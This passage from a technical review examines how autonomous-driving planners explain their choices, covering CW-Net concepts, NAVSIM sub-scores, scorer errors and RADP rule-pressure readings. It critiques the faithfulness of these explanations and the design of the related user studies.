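They describe what the car is doing now, however, while CW-Net's concepts partly describe its planned motion. In the first preprint, the display shows scores for the candidate path that the planner has just selected, which extends a few seconds into the future. A rising score for "stopped" or "slow" can therefore signal braking before the speed changes. Participants could use this as an early warning without learning why the car will brake. The most useful comparison would show both groups the planned path on the map and only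 one group the concepts. If the concepts still improved predictions, they would be adding information that the path doesn't provide.

Some of the improvement might come from excluding people who failed the attention checks, though this is normal practice in online research. The display of concepts may have been more tiring to follow than a speed and a steering angle. If more people failed the checks when shown the concepts, those who remained in that condition would have been unusually attentive. Reporting how many people were dropped from each condition would show whether this happened.

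None of the participants had to drive or monitor a real road while reading the scores. According to The Rundown, the project's website warns that an interface for production cars must avoid distracting the driver. An online study can show that the concepts contain useful information, but people at a computer can give the display more attention than a driver can.

### A human was driving in the public-road recordings

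The Rundown states that a person was driving the vehicle manually when it collected the public-road recordings for the 99-person study. The other public accounts are consistent with this but less specific. Tomov writes that an experienced safety operator was in the driver's seat on the roads around Las Vegas, which could describe manual or self-driving operation. MIT News refers only to real driving situations captured there.

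CW-Net can produce concept scores while a person drives the car. The planner still selects a path but doesn't control the car, and a moment later it plans again from wherever the driver has taken the car. "The car's next action" could therefore mean either how the recorded vehicle moved, which the driver decided, or which path the planner selected. The public summaries don't specify which of these the researchers used to mark predictions as right or wrong.

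Whether answers are marked against the planner's choice or the recorded motion matters most when the planner makes a mistake. Suppose the road ahead is empty, but the planner registers a stopped vehicle and chooses to brake, while the human driver in the recording continues. A participant who sees "approaching stopped vehicle" light up and predicts braking has understood the planner correctly, but would be marked wrong against the recorded motion. People would then lose points for understanding the planner's faults, which the explanations are supposed to reveal.

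When the planner is correct about the traffic, both methods give the same result. If a van is stopped in the lane, for example, the planner's output is to brake and the human driver also brakes. The concept helps the participant predict this, but so might any accurate caption reading "stopped vehicle ahead", including one taken directly from the perception system. If the researchers marked answers against the recorded motion, their result would therefore show that CW-Net's concepts help people anticipate ordinary human driving. It is reasonable that the concepts would do this, since the planner learned from human drivers, but anticipating an experimental planner is a different task.

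Scoring answers against the planner's choices would bring the study closer to its purpose, but it would still miss behaviour that builds up over time, as when the car got stuck near parked vehicles in the pickup-zone incident. On a manual drive, the human keeps going even if the planner would hesitate, so the planner's hesitation never affects what happens next. The recordings would also contain no stops caused by the wrapper or a backup system acting on the planner's path.

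The same uncertainty affects the improvement during surprising events. In the recorded motion of a manually driven car, surprises come from other road users or the human driver, so phantom braking like that seen at the traffic cone can't appear. It could appear in the planner's choices, but only if the researchers looked for moments when those choices were strange. MIT News's claim that explanations help people predict how an autonomous vehicle will behave is therefore justified only to the extent that the study tested people's predictions of the planner's choices.

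Recordings from the closed track could provide a more direct test, because the car was in self-driving mode there. Researchers could pause each video before the car reacts, ask participants to predict what comes next, and compare their answers with what happened. They would need to ask separately which path the planner will choose and how the car will move. In the cyclist tests, a participant who trusted the low concept score would correctly expect the planner to choose a path through the cyclist, but would wrongly expect the car to keep going, when it stopped every time.

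## Planners that score safety, comfort and progress separately

Most of CW-Net's concepts describe the scene, but other planners score each possible path on qualities such as whether it would end in a collision, how far the car would get and how rough the ride would be. They learn to estimate these sub-scores from NAVSIM, a public benchmark built from nuPlan's recordings. Sub-scores can explain why a car chose one path over another if the estimates are accurate and the benchmark's definition of good driving is sensible.

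### The five parts of the score

NAVSIM simulates a path for four seconds and calculates five values. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iPad*, give the exact rules.

| Part | What the simulator checks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision (NC) | Whether the car's outline overlaps anything else, ignoring collisions that aren't its fault | 0 for a road user, 0.5 for a static object, otherwise 1 |
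| Drivable area compliance (DAC) | Whether any corner of the car leaves the drivable area | 0 or 1 |
| Time to collision (TTC) | Whether the car, if it held its speed and heading, would ever be less than 1 second from a collision | 0 or 1 |
| Ego progress (EP) | Distance along the route, as a share of what a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Whether acceleration, jerk or turning rate exceeds a fixed limit | 0 or 1 |

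The total is called the PDM score:

PDM score = NC × DAC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 Comfort) / 12

The first two parts multiply everything else, so a path that hits a pedestrian or leaves the road scores 0, however fast and smooth it is. The other three parts form a weighted average, so a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. Failing the time-to-collision check lowers the score by 5/12 (0.417), as much as making no progress. Failing the comfort check lowers it by 0.167, as much as losing 40% of the possible progress.

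Three of the five values record only whether the path stayed within a limit, not by how much. A path that comes within 1.1 seconds of a collision gets the same TTC value as one that never comes within ten seconds. Following three metres behind another car also passes if both cars hold the same speed, because the gap isn't closing. DriveIRL's safety filter was stricter, since it assumed that the vehicle ahead would brake hard. The comfort limits are also loose. They allow braking of up to 4.05 m/s², which is probably harder than a passenger would expect after reading "comfortable" on a display. Braking at a steady 4 m/s² stops a car from 50 km/h in about three and a half seconds.

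### Training labels from replayed traffic

Nobody has to label these qualities by hand. For each candidate path, the training software does the following:

1. It loads a recorded scene, including the map and the tracks of all other road users.
2. A simulated controller steers a simple model of the car along the path, in steps of a tenth of a second.
3. The other road users move exactly as they did in the recording.
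4. Fixed rules check the simulated motion and output the five values.

The scorer then learns to predict the result from the car's sensor data at the start of the scene, because a car on the road has no recording of the next four seconds.

The simulator can label each candidate path separately, so small differences between paths are easier to interpret than they were in CW-Net. If a planner estimates a higher collision risk for path A than for path B, someone can check that difference against the simulator. The labels still depend on nuPlan's object tracks, so a pedestrian missing from the tracks can't cause a simulated collision.

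The replayed traffic also can't react. If a candidate path takes the car out in front of a van, the recorded van carries on and hits the car, although a real driver might have braked. Replay can also make a path look better than it is. If a recorded driver gave way to the human-driven car, that driver gives way to every candidate, even one that arrives so late that a real driver would have gone first.

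Guo and colleagues took 20 saved versions of their iPad planner from different points in training and compared their replay scores with their driving on Bench2Drive, a set of hazardous simulated routes where other traffic reacts to the car. Versions that made more progress in the replay also drove better on Bench2Drive. Versions with better collision and time-to-collision values drove worse, which Guo and colleagues attribute to the lack of reactions in the replay. Better comfort values also went with worse driving, probably because the routes often require abrupt braking. Twenty versions of one planner are weak evidence, and the checks for these routes differed slightly from NAVSIM's. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a better collision sub-score as proof of safer driving.

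### Why path B and not path A

Suppose the car is closing in on a slow van. On path A it keeps its speed, on path B it slows down, and on path C it swerves around the van with one wheel off the road. The values below are invented.

| | Path A | Path B | Path C |
|---|---|---|---|
| No at-fault collision | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Drivable area | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Progress | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Time to collision | 0 | 1 | 1 |
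| Comfort | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PDM score | 0.542 | 0.833 | 0 |

B wins. Since A and B both pass the vetoes, the difference between them splits into one term for each remaining part:

B − A = [5 (0.6 − 0.9) + 5 (1 − 0) + 2 (1 − 1)] / 12 = −0.125 + 0.417 + 0 = 0.292

In words, the car slowed down because keeping its speed would have brought it within a second of hitting the van, and this outweighed the lost progress. This explanation is called contrastive because it gives the reason one thing happened instead of a specific alternative. It leaves out comfort because, although path B was comfortable, that didn't affect the choice between A and B. A list of path B's good qualities would have included it.

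Path C needs a different kind of sentence, because a veto doesn't add or subtract a fixed amount. If C had stayed on the road, it would have scored 1 and won, so leaving the road is the whole reason it lost. Suppose C would also hit a pedestrian on the verge. Both vetoes are then 0, and correcting either one alone leaves the total at 0. Someone who tested the explanation by changing one sub-score at a time would wrongly conclude that neither the pedestrian nor the road edge mattered. An explanation therefore has to list every veto that a path fails.

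Comparing the chosen path with the best path that makes a different manoeuvre, such as carrying on instead of slowing down, would usually be more informative than comparing it with the path that has the second-highest score. The second-highest path is often nearly identical to the chosen one, and it doesn't help a passenger to know that the chosen path gets 40 centimetres further.

Sometimes the score gives no reason to prefer one path over another. *CLOVER* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates 64 candidate paths per scene. Across 12,146 test scenes, 35% of the candidates had a perfect true score, or about 23 per scene on average. The planner still has to pick one, and tiny errors in the predicted sub-scores may determine which. A display that reported several equally good paths would be more accurate than one that presented those errors as a reason for the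 choice.

### How much of the choice the sub-scores explain

Planners trained on NAVSIM's score differ in whether they predict its parts and in what else affects the choice.

iPad doesn't predict the parts. It refines 64 candidates in several rounds and estimates a single total for each. It also predicts whether each path stays on the road and which road user it would hit first. These predictions could help a person make sense of a low total, but the total isn't computed from them. In this respect they resemble the concepts in CW-Net's parallel variant.

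*Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents ZTRS, a planner that estimates sub-scores for each of up to 16,384 fixed paths. ZTRS also learns a preference among the paths from their total scores, without imitating the human driver in each scene. It chooses a path using a weighted average of the sub-scores and this preference, which isn't tied to any one named criterion. The sub-scores therefore explain only part of the choice, and a full explanation would also have to show how much the preference contributed.

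SparseDriveV2 combines its predicted sub-scores using the benchmark's own weights, but only at the last stage. Before that, it filters path shapes and speed profiles separately, which leaves 400 candidates from its large library. Sun and colleagues train the filters to favour shapes and speeds close to the human driver's. If a passenger asks why the car didn't take a path that the filters removed, the accurate answer is that its shape or speed looked too unlike human driving, and that no safety or comfort estimate was involved in removing it.

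In its basic form, CLOVER predicts the sub-scores for all 64 candidates, combines them with the official formula and picks the candidate with the highest total, so the sub-scores fully account for its choice. The scorer in *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), works in the same way but is an add-on for existing planners. They added it to DiffusionDrive and MeanFuser without changing how either generates its candidates. The scorer has nine networks that share no weights, and each predicts one part of the extended score described below.

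Both designs resemble a concept bottleneck with a fixed, published last step. Each sub-score is trained on its own labels rather than on another planner's choices, so leakage is less of a concern than in CW-Net. A network might still predict collisions from a shortcut, such as how narrow the street looks.

| Planner | Predicts for each path | Chooses by | PDM score | Extended score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
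| iPad | The total only | Highest total | 91.7 | – |
| ZTRS | The parts and a general preference | Weighted average of both | – | 86.2 |
| SparseDriveV2 | The parts, for the last few hundred paths | Benchmark's weights | 92.0 | 90.1 |
| CLOVER | The parts | Benchmark's formula, with an added term for the extended score | 94.5 | 90.4 |
| MeanFuser with the scorer by Li, Zhang and colleagues | The parts, in separate networks | Benchmark's formula | 89.9 | 90.4 |

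The scores are out of 100 and come from NAVSIM's standard test scenes. The human drivers in the recordings get a PDM score of 94.8. The planners use different image networks and candidate generators, so the table doesn't show that one way of combining sub-scores is better than another. ZTRS's score also appears to come from an older version of the scoring code, which gave lower results.

Comfort hardly affects the differences in PDM score between recent planners, because nearly all of them score 100 or close to it for comfort. It can still explain why a planner rejected a particular jerky path.

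### The extended score and its adjustments

NAVSIM's second version adds two vetoes and changes the average:

Extended score = NC × DAC × DDC × TLC × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 HC + 2 EC) / 16

DDC checks that the car drives in the right direction, TLC checks that it obeys traffic lights, and LK checks that it keeps to its lane. Two comfort checks replace the old one. History comfort (HC) takes the car's recent motion into account, and extended comfort (EC) checks that successive plans are consistent with each other.

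The original formula has no traffic-light veto, so a path that runs a red light can score a perfect 1 as long as it hits nothing and passes the other checks. An explanation based on that formula's parts would then describe the path as safe, comfortable and quick.

The extended score also sets a planner's value for a check to 1, even if the planner failed it, when the human driver in the recording failed the same check. This is sensible when, for example, the only way past a parked lorry is to leave the lane. But a lane-keeping value of 1 can then mean either that the planner kept to its lane or that it left the lane as the human did. The adjustment is also impossible on the road, where there is no human drive to compare with.

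NAVSIM's original code didn't apply this adjustment properly. Correcting the code raised SparseDriveV2's score from 86.7 to 90.1 with no change to its driving. This 3.4-point increase is larger than the gaps between the leading planners.

Extended comfort caused a different difficulty for CLOVER. Because its candidates are so varied, the planner often switched between near-equal paths from one moment to the next, and its EC value was only 35.0. An explanation that compared the winner with its rivals would have kept changing too. Ang and colleagues therefore trained a second, simpler planner that outputs one steady path, called the anchor, and penalised candidates that strayed from it:

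Q = 2.00 s − 0.20 (d / 5) − 0.50 (h / 0.35)

Here s is the predicted score, d is the typical distance from the anchor in metres, and h is the typical difference in heading in radians. The planner chooses the path with the highest Q. EC rose to 75.5 and the total rose from 89.3 to 90.4, but progress fell from 92.4 to 86.9.

With this change, the sub-scores no longer fully explain the choice. A candidate whose heading differs from the anchor's by 0.1 radians, or about six degrees, loses 0.143, and its predicted score has to be 0.07 higher to compensate. The car may therefore reject the path with the best sub-scores because another planner would have steered slightly differently, and a faithful explanation would have to include that reason.

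Ang and colleagues chose the three weights in Q by searching over many combinations on what they call the "validation/evaluation split". If this split included the test scenes, 90.4 is slightly too high. The improvement still looks solid, since all 15 settings they list scored at least 90.0.

The benchmark's weights are also a human choice. In the example with the van, path B would still beat path A as long as the weight on time to collision, currently 5, stayed above 1.5, so the explanation doesn't depend much on the exact number. But a car that is already stationary and stays put can score 7/12, or 0.583, which is more than path A's 0.542, even though path A never hits anything and covers 90% of the possible distance. That result is harder to defend, because whether waiting is better than a brief close approach depends on the traffic and on who is behind, and the formula ranks them the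 same way in every case. A display could at least show how far a weight would have to move before the choice changed.

### When the estimates are wrong

In the simulator, a veto is nearly always 0 or 1. A learned scorer outputs a value in between, such as 0.9, so the veto lowers a path's score instead of reducing it to zero. Suppose path D gets as far as path A but passes the time-to-collision check, so its weighted average is 0.958. Path B's weighted average is 0.833. The scorer gives D a 0.90 chance of staying on the road and B a 0.99 chance. If the planner multiplies these estimates without rounding them, D scores higher than B (0.863 against 0.825), even though D is more likely to leave the road.

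The car then takes D because it covers more ground, despite an estimated one-in-ten chance of leaving the road. The planner would keep choosing D until its chance of staying on the road fell below about 0.86. Choosing paths this way may be good for maximising an average benchmark score, but few passengers would accept "more progress" as a justification for the risk. A planner could instead reject every path below a fixed threshold, such as 0.99, before comparing the rest. The threshold would have to allow for the scorer's errors, or the planner might reject every path.

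Li, Zhang and colleagues measured how often such errors get through. When they trained their scorer only on MeanFuser's own candidates, the chosen path failed a veto in 3.70% of test scenes (about 450 out of 12,146) and left the drivable area in 2.05%. All eight of MeanFuser's candidates left the drivable area in only 0.85% of scenes. In at least 1.2% of scenes, therefore, the scorer chose a path that left the drivable area even though at least one candidate stayed inside it. In most of those cases, a display would presumably have shown a reassuring value for the drivable area.

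Scoring is difficult partly because moving a path by a few centimetres can change its label from 1 to 0. Good planners generate few paths near that boundary, so the scorer's training data contains few examples of it. Li, Zhang and colleagues created more by bending the human driver's path towards the road edge or moving it closer to the vehicle ahead, and used the simulator to find paths that just passed or just failed. Adding these examples to the training data reduced veto failures to 3.35%. Adding the same number of randomly sampled paths helped much less. Progress and lane keeping got slightly worse.

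CLOVER's high scores are fairly reliable. Of the candidates it rated at 0.95 or more, 97% had a true score of at least 0.90. It is less reliable at picking the best path. The paths it chose had an average true score of 0.945, while the best of the 64 candidates averaged 0.994. When the planner passes over a better path, its sub-scores still explain the choice faithfully, but at least one of them is wrong about the paths. These figures are for the total score, but a person reading "time to collision: passed" needs to know the precision and recall of that estimate.

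### Optimising against the scorer

The scorer's errors do more harm when another process searches for paths that the scorer rates highly. Ang and colleagues saw this when they updated CLOVER's path generator and scorer together. The generator moved towards paths that the scorer overrated, the scorer changed in turn, and the PDM score fell below 10. Their solution was to retrain the scorer on the simulator's values for the current candidates, then move the generator a small step towards the paths that the scorer rates highly, and repeat.

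*Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, by Xu, Zablocki and colleagues (2026), presents TOAD, a method that searches for a better path while the car is choosing one. TOAD makes random variations of the path a planner has chosen, scores them, keeps the best eighth and varies those again. It raised the iPad planner's PDM score from 91.7 to 93.4. With a stronger planner it reached 94.7, almost the same as the human drivers' score.

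TOAD works with only some scorers. When Xu, Zablocki and colleagues used scorers trained on a fixed library of paths, like the one in ZTRS, the search made driving worse than no search. Those scorers were accurate only on the paths in their library. Even with a better scorer, TOAD penalises paths that move far from the original choice, because the search could otherwise find paths that the scorer rates highly but can't score reliably. It also calculates comfort directly from the planned accelerations instead of relying on a learned estimate.

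This finding also matters for contrastive explanations. A passenger who asks "why didn't you pull in behind that lorry?" may be describing a path that was never among the planner's candidates. The planner could still score that path, but it may be unlike any the scorer was trained on. Even if the scorer ranks the planner's own candidates well, the resulting explanation of why the passenger's path was worse could be confident and wrong.

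### What the metric leaves out

Even perfect sub-scores would justify a path only by what the benchmark measures. Neither version of the score includes the speed limit, for example, or how much room the car leaves when it passes a cyclist. A car that drives past with 30 centimetres to spare is not on course to hit the cyclist, so it can pass both the collision and the time-to-collision checks. Li, Chang and colleagues show a scene in which ZTRS gives a cyclist more room than the human driver did. That seems like good driving, but if both paths pass every check, the sub-scores give no reason to prefer the wider one.

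The choice of sub-scores in the reward also affects how the planner drives. When Li, Chang and colleagues trained ZTRS with only the safety parts of the extended score as its reward, the car drove cautiously and jerkily, scoring 63.3 for progress and 24.5 for extended comfort. Adding progress to the reward raised the progress score to 83.8. Adding comfort as well raised extended comfort to 77.2, but the collision score was 97.8, down from 98.6 with safety alone. An explanation based on sub-scores can describe these trade-offs but can't show that they are the right ones.

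Human ratings of planned paths, which the Waymo E2E benchmark uses, offer a partial check on NAVSIM's PDM score. *NTR* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) changed how a planner of this type condenses its camera images, and the planner's Waymo rating rose from 7.71 to 8.00. Its PDM score was 94.1 with the same change, compared with 93.7 for the published original. Both measures improved, but this is a single comparison, and the raters judged the paths, not any explanation of them.

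The experiments on these planners measure driving, not whether people can use sub-scores to understand or predict a car's choices. Vetoes might be particularly confusing. Someone who sees four values of 1 and a single 0 could easily think the path is fairly good, even though the 0 makes its total 0. Researchers could test this by showing people the sub-scores of two paths, asking which one the planner will take, and then changing one value and asking again. Half the participants could see all the values, and the other half could see a single contrastive sentence, such as "slowing down avoids coming within a second of the van".

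## RADP: reporting how strongly each driving rule presses on a path

Sub-scores suit a planner that picks from a list of candidate trajectories, because they show how the chosen one differs from the others. Some planners generate only one path, so there are no alternatives to compare it with. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (Ye, Lv and colleagues, September 2026) presents a way to explain such a planner. Its Rule-Aligned Diffusion Planner (RADP) outputs six readings along with the path, one for each driving rule. Each reading estimates how much a small change to the path would change the penalty for breaking that rule. The readings can point to a rule that the path does not fully satisfy, but they are weak evidence of why the planner chose the path.

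### Generating a path from noise

RADP is a modified version of Diffusion Planner, which Zheng, Liang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Diffusion-Based Planning for Autonomous Driving with Flexible Guidance*. During training, software adds random noise to recorded human driving, and a network learns to recover the original path. On the road, the network starts from noise and removes it in several steps, using the map, the route and the surrounding traffic, to produce a path for the next eight seconds. It predicts the paths of nearby vehicles at the same time. Different starting noise can lead to different manoeuvres. At one junction, with no route given, the planner sometimes turned left, sometimes right and sometimes went straight.

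This training rewards likeness to human driving and contains no explicit rules. Zheng and colleagues showed how to add rules while the car is driving, by shifting the path at each denoising step in the direction that lowers a penalty. In one of their examples, a collision penalty alone sent the car off the road to avoid a vehicle approaching from behind. Adding a penalty for leaving the drivable area kept it on the road. They were sceptical of using safety penalties in training instead, because the penalties often conflict with other goals and the planner doesn't learn to recover from mistakes. RADP uses safety penalties in training and applies no rules while driving.

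### The six rule costs

Each rule has a cost that is close to zero while the path obeys the rule and grows smoothly as the violation gets worse.

| Rule | What raises the cost | Weight in training |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | A gap to another road user below the safe distance | 2.5 |
| Lane | Part of the car outside the route's corridor | 0.8 |
| Speed limit | Driving above the legal limit | 0.8 |
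| Kinematics | Braking, acceleration or turning beyond fixed physical limits | 0.5 |
| Comfort | High jerk or abrupt changes in curvature | 0.8 |
| Progress | Falling short of a target distance along the route | 1.5 |

The collision rule calculates a safe distance from the closing speed c, the rate at which the gap is shrinking, in metres per second:

d_safe = 0.5 + 0.8c + c² / (2 × 4)

The safe distance is the sum of a fixed margin of half a metre, the distance covered in 0.8 seconds, and the distance needed to brake at 4 m/s². At a closing speed of 5 m/s (18 km/h), that is 0.5 + 4 + 3.125 = 7.625 metres. If the path leaves only 6 metres at that moment, it falls short by 1.625 metres. Dividing the shortfall by 0.5 metres and squaring the result gives a cost of roughly 10.6. If the path leaves 9 metres, the cost is practically zero.

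The rule does not apply to road users more than 20 metres away. Above a closing speed of about 35 km/h, the formula gives a safe distance of more than 20 metres, so the rule can't enforce the full distance. At 50 km/h, for example, the safe distance is 36 metres. A path that keeps heading for a stationary van is still penalised later in the eight seconds, when the van comes within range.

The progress rule still partly imitates the human driver, because its target is normally the distance the driver covered in the recording. Without a recording, the target is a reachable distance estimated from the current speed.

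Ye and colleagues add the six costs to Diffusion Planner's original training loss:

L = L_diffusion + 0.004 × Σ w_i J_i, where the sum runs over the six rules

Here J_i is the cost of rule i, rescaled so that no rule dominates just because its numbers are large, and w_i is its weight. Most of the original network stays fixed, and training adjusts only small added layers.

### From a cost to a reading

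The gradient of a cost shows how the cost responds to a small change in each number that describes the path. In the example with the 6-metre gap, the cost falls by about 13 per metre of extra room if the closing speed stays the same, so ten more centimetres would lower it by about 1.3. With a 9-metre gap, ten more centimetres would make no difference because the path already satisfies the rule.

Ye and colleagues call the size of this gradient rule pressure. They average it over the D numbers that describe the path and compress the result:

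g_i = √[(1/D) Σ (∂J_i/∂x_j)²]

A_i = log(1 + g_i / κ_i)

A_i is the reading for rule i, and the constant κ_i is the 75th percentile of that rule's gradients in a sample of training data. A reading of 0.69 means that the gradient equals κ_i, and a reading of 1.39 means that it is three times κ_i.

Each rule has its own κ_i, so a reading compares a rule with its usual level. A speed reading above the collision reading doesn't mean the speed limit mattered more in planning, and the calculation doesn't include the weights used in training. The reading also omits direction, so collision and lane could both read high when one cost would fall if the car moved left and the other if it moved right.

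Calculating all six gradients during driving raised the time for each planning step from 251 to 465 milliseconds on the test graphics card. Ye and colleagues therefore trained a small reporting network to estimate the readings. They froze the planner, stored 100,000 examples of its paths with the exact gradients, and trained the network to reproduce both the values and their order. Its inputs are the planner's internal description of the car at the last denoising step, the shape of the path, and the encoded scene. The network adds no measurable delay to planning.

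### Driving with the rules

Ye and colleagues compared RADP with Diffusion Planner in nuPlan's simulator, using traffic that reacts to the car. All values are out of 100, and higher is better.

| Test split | Planner | Score | Collision | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| val14 | Diffusion Planner | 82.70 | 92.98 | 87.84 | 96.60 |
| val14 | RADP | 81.37 | 94.01 | 89.53 | 94.90 |
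| test14-random | Diffusion Planner | 82.82 | 94.06 | 89.66 | 97.70 |
| test14-random | RADP | 84.48 | 96.36 | 91.95 | 96.93 |
| test14-hard | Diffusion Planner | 68.94 | 86.95 | 79.78 | 92.65 |
| test14-hard | RADP | 70.62 | 92.10 | 83.46 | 90.07 |

RADP had fewer collisions and made less progress on all three splits. On val14 the lost progress outweighed the gain in safety, so the total score fell.

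Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced the hard split in *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving*. They ran the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on 100 scenarios from each of 14 types and kept the 20 from each type where it did worst. The split therefore has at most 280 scenarios, and RADP's gain of 5.15 points in the collision metric corresponds to about 14 of them.

Some of the change came from the extra training rather than the rules. When Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Diffusion Planner the same way but without rule costs, its collision metric on the hard split rose to 88.42 and its progress fell to 90.44. The rules therefore account for about 3.7 of the 5.2 points gained on collisions, but for very little of the lost progress. Fine-tuning with the rules but without the rescaling gave a collision metric of 85.11, lower than before fine-tuning. This supports Zheng and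 colleagues' warning that badly balanced safety penalties in training can backfire.

Applying a collision penalty during driving did much worse, with a score of 59.92 and a collision metric of 76.65. Ye and colleagues take this as support for putting rules into training. But the comparison is uneven because the driving-time version had only the collision rule, while RADP had all six.

The 1.68-point gain in total score on the hard split is small enough that chance may explain part of it. Ye and colleagues report a single random seed for RADP's training. *ExecDiffuser* (Pei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average score of 69.22 on this split across five training runs of Diffusion Planner. Its comparisons of other pairs of planners on the split had a margin of error of about one point either way. When the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, RADP had no advantage, scoring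 74.80 compared with 75.01 for Diffusion Planner.

RADP has the highest score on the hard split among the learned planners that Ye and colleagues list. But PDM-Closed scores 75.19, even though the split consists of the scenarios it handles worst, and the planner by Pei and colleagues scores 74.61. The recorded human drives score only 68.80 with reactive traffic, compared with 85.96 when the traffic replays its recorded movements. The lower human score doesn't mean that RADP drives better than people. Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *nuPlan-R* that nuPlan's simulated drivers respond only to the vehicle ahead and often fail to cooperate at junctions, so a human drive that depended on another driver giving way can end in a crash.

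### How accurate the live readings are

The reporting network reproduces the exact gradients only moderately well. Across the three splits, the rank correlation between its readings and the exact gradients averages 0.54 to 0.57, where 1 is a perfect match in order. The average error is 0.20 to 0.24, which is large given that a gradient of 0.69 is already fairly high. The network gives its highest reading to the rule with the highest exact gradient in about 71% of moments. That is above the 17% expected from picking one of the six rules at random, but always naming the same rule would also do well if that rule usually has the highest gradient.

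Ye and colleagues also tested whether high readings precede driving problems. They compared each reading with what happened in the same simulated drive over the next two seconds for collisions and the next eight for most other risks. On val14, the rank correlation was 0.16 for collisions, 0.23 for the lane boundary, 0.30 for speeding and 0.32 for lack of progress. The correlations were close to zero after they shuffled the readings within each drive, so this relationship depends on the timing of the readings. Violations of the comfort and kinematic limits were too rare for a useful test.

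These correlations are weak for a warning display. In the 10% of moments with the highest collision readings, a collision followed within two seconds about 1.6 times as often as in the drive as a whole (uncertainty range 1.2 to 2.0).

The collision reading scored 0.51 on a measure that summarises precision across all possible alarm thresholds. Ye and colleagues compare this with the 2.4% of moments that preceded or included a collision, which makes the result look more impressive than it is. The 0.51 is an average over only the drives that qualified for the measure, which excludes drives without a collision because they have nothing to detect. The collision metric of 94.01 implies that at least 6% of drives had a collision. If those drives contained all of the 2.4%, up to 40% of their moments would count as preceding or including a collision, and random readings could score up to about 0.40.

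Comparing the readings with a simpler measure, such as the current gap to the nearest vehicle, would show whether they add any information about later collisions. The collision cost and the chance of a crash both depend on that gap, so the gap alone would probably correlate with later collisions.

### What a reading justifies

Suppose the car swerves round a stopped van, pulling out early and passing with a metre to spare. Its left side goes 40 centimetres beyond the route's corridor. As the car passes, the gap is no longer closing, so the safe distance is only half a metre and the collision reading is near zero. The lane reading is higher because moving the path back would lower the lane cost. A passenger who sees "lane" light up could easily think that the lane rule made the car swerve, when in fact the swerve broke that rule. The planner may have learned from the collision rule to leave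 that much room, but the collision reading is low because the path already satisfies the rule.

This is a general weakness of gradients as explanations. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) illustrate it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

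High readings therefore tend to indicate problems the planner has not resolved. In a left turn from the hard split, the collision reading rose around two close encounters, and the lane reading rose as the car approached the edge of its corridor and then crossed it. An engineer could use these readings to find paths that come too close to a limit, but they would be much less useful for finding out which rule made the planner slow down or turn.

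The readings are also not causally faithful because, like the concepts in CW-Net's parallel variant, they have no effect on the path. The exact gradients wouldn't solve this. The rule costs shaped the planner during training, but RADP doesn't use them when it generates a path. "Pressure" describes what would happen if someone adjusted the finished path to lower those costs. Ye and colleagues say they want to find out "which rules drive trajectory adjustments", but they leave intervention tests to future work.

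One such test would be to train six more versions of the planner, each without one of the rules, and run them in the same scenes. If removing the collision rule changed the path most where RADP's collision reading was high, the reading would be a fair guide to that rule's influence. *Can Attribution Predict Risk?* (2026) applies the same principle to camera images. Its method looks for image regions that substantially change the planned path when removed and are enough on their own to reproduce the original path.

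Ye and colleagues did not test the readings on people. A study would need to check whether people interpret a high reading as the reason for a manoeuvre or as a sign that a rule is under strain, because the two interpretations can lead to opposite conclusions.

### Rules ranked by priority

*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes rulebooks, in which engineers state which rule takes priority when two conflict. Each rule has a measure of how badly a path violates it. Path A is at least as good as path B if, for every rule that A violates more, there is a higher-priority rule that A violates less.

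For example, if a car can't stop in time for an obstacle but can swerve across a double solid line, it swerves, because the rule against collisions ranks above the rule about the line. If the swerve would hit an oncoming car, a rulebook that ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions keeps the car in its lane. In both cases, the explanation gives the two conflicting rules and their order. This is closer to a justification than a list of pressures is, and people can also dispute the order.

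RADP's weights don't guarantee an order of priority among the rules, since enough progress or comfort can outweigh a collision cost. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) shows how to choose rewards that do. Satisfying each of three rules earns about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points in order of priority, so the first rule is worth more than the other two together. A small extra term separates paths that satisfy the same rules. The paper's planner uses this reward to choose its path.

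*Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller with four levels of penalty, for safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. It replans ten times a second and logs how far each plan violates each rule, so that auditors can review the record. Unlike RADP's readings, these violations come from constraints that the controller used to choose the path. The priorities are not strict, so a large enough benefit at a lower level can outweigh a small safety violation.

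A clear ranking may still be the wrong one for a particular scene. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) compared a rulebook's choices between pairs of paths with people's preferences, and the two agreed about 81% of the time. Individual people agreed with the majority only about 84% of the time, so the rulebook had little room to do better. In one scene where pedestrians came close to the car, the rulebook favoured an evasive manoeuvre, but most people preferred the car to hold its course. The comparison didn't test whether a rulebook helps people understand a car or predict what it will do.

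Chang and colleagues also found that the stated reason can depend on technical details. They changed the rulebook's test for whether another vehicle is ahead of the car or beside it, using the car's current heading instead of its future path. The preferred path changed in only 23 comparisons, but the deciding rule changed in 251, so in at least 228 comparisons the rulebook ranked the same path higher for a different reason.

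## Concepts in camera-based driving models

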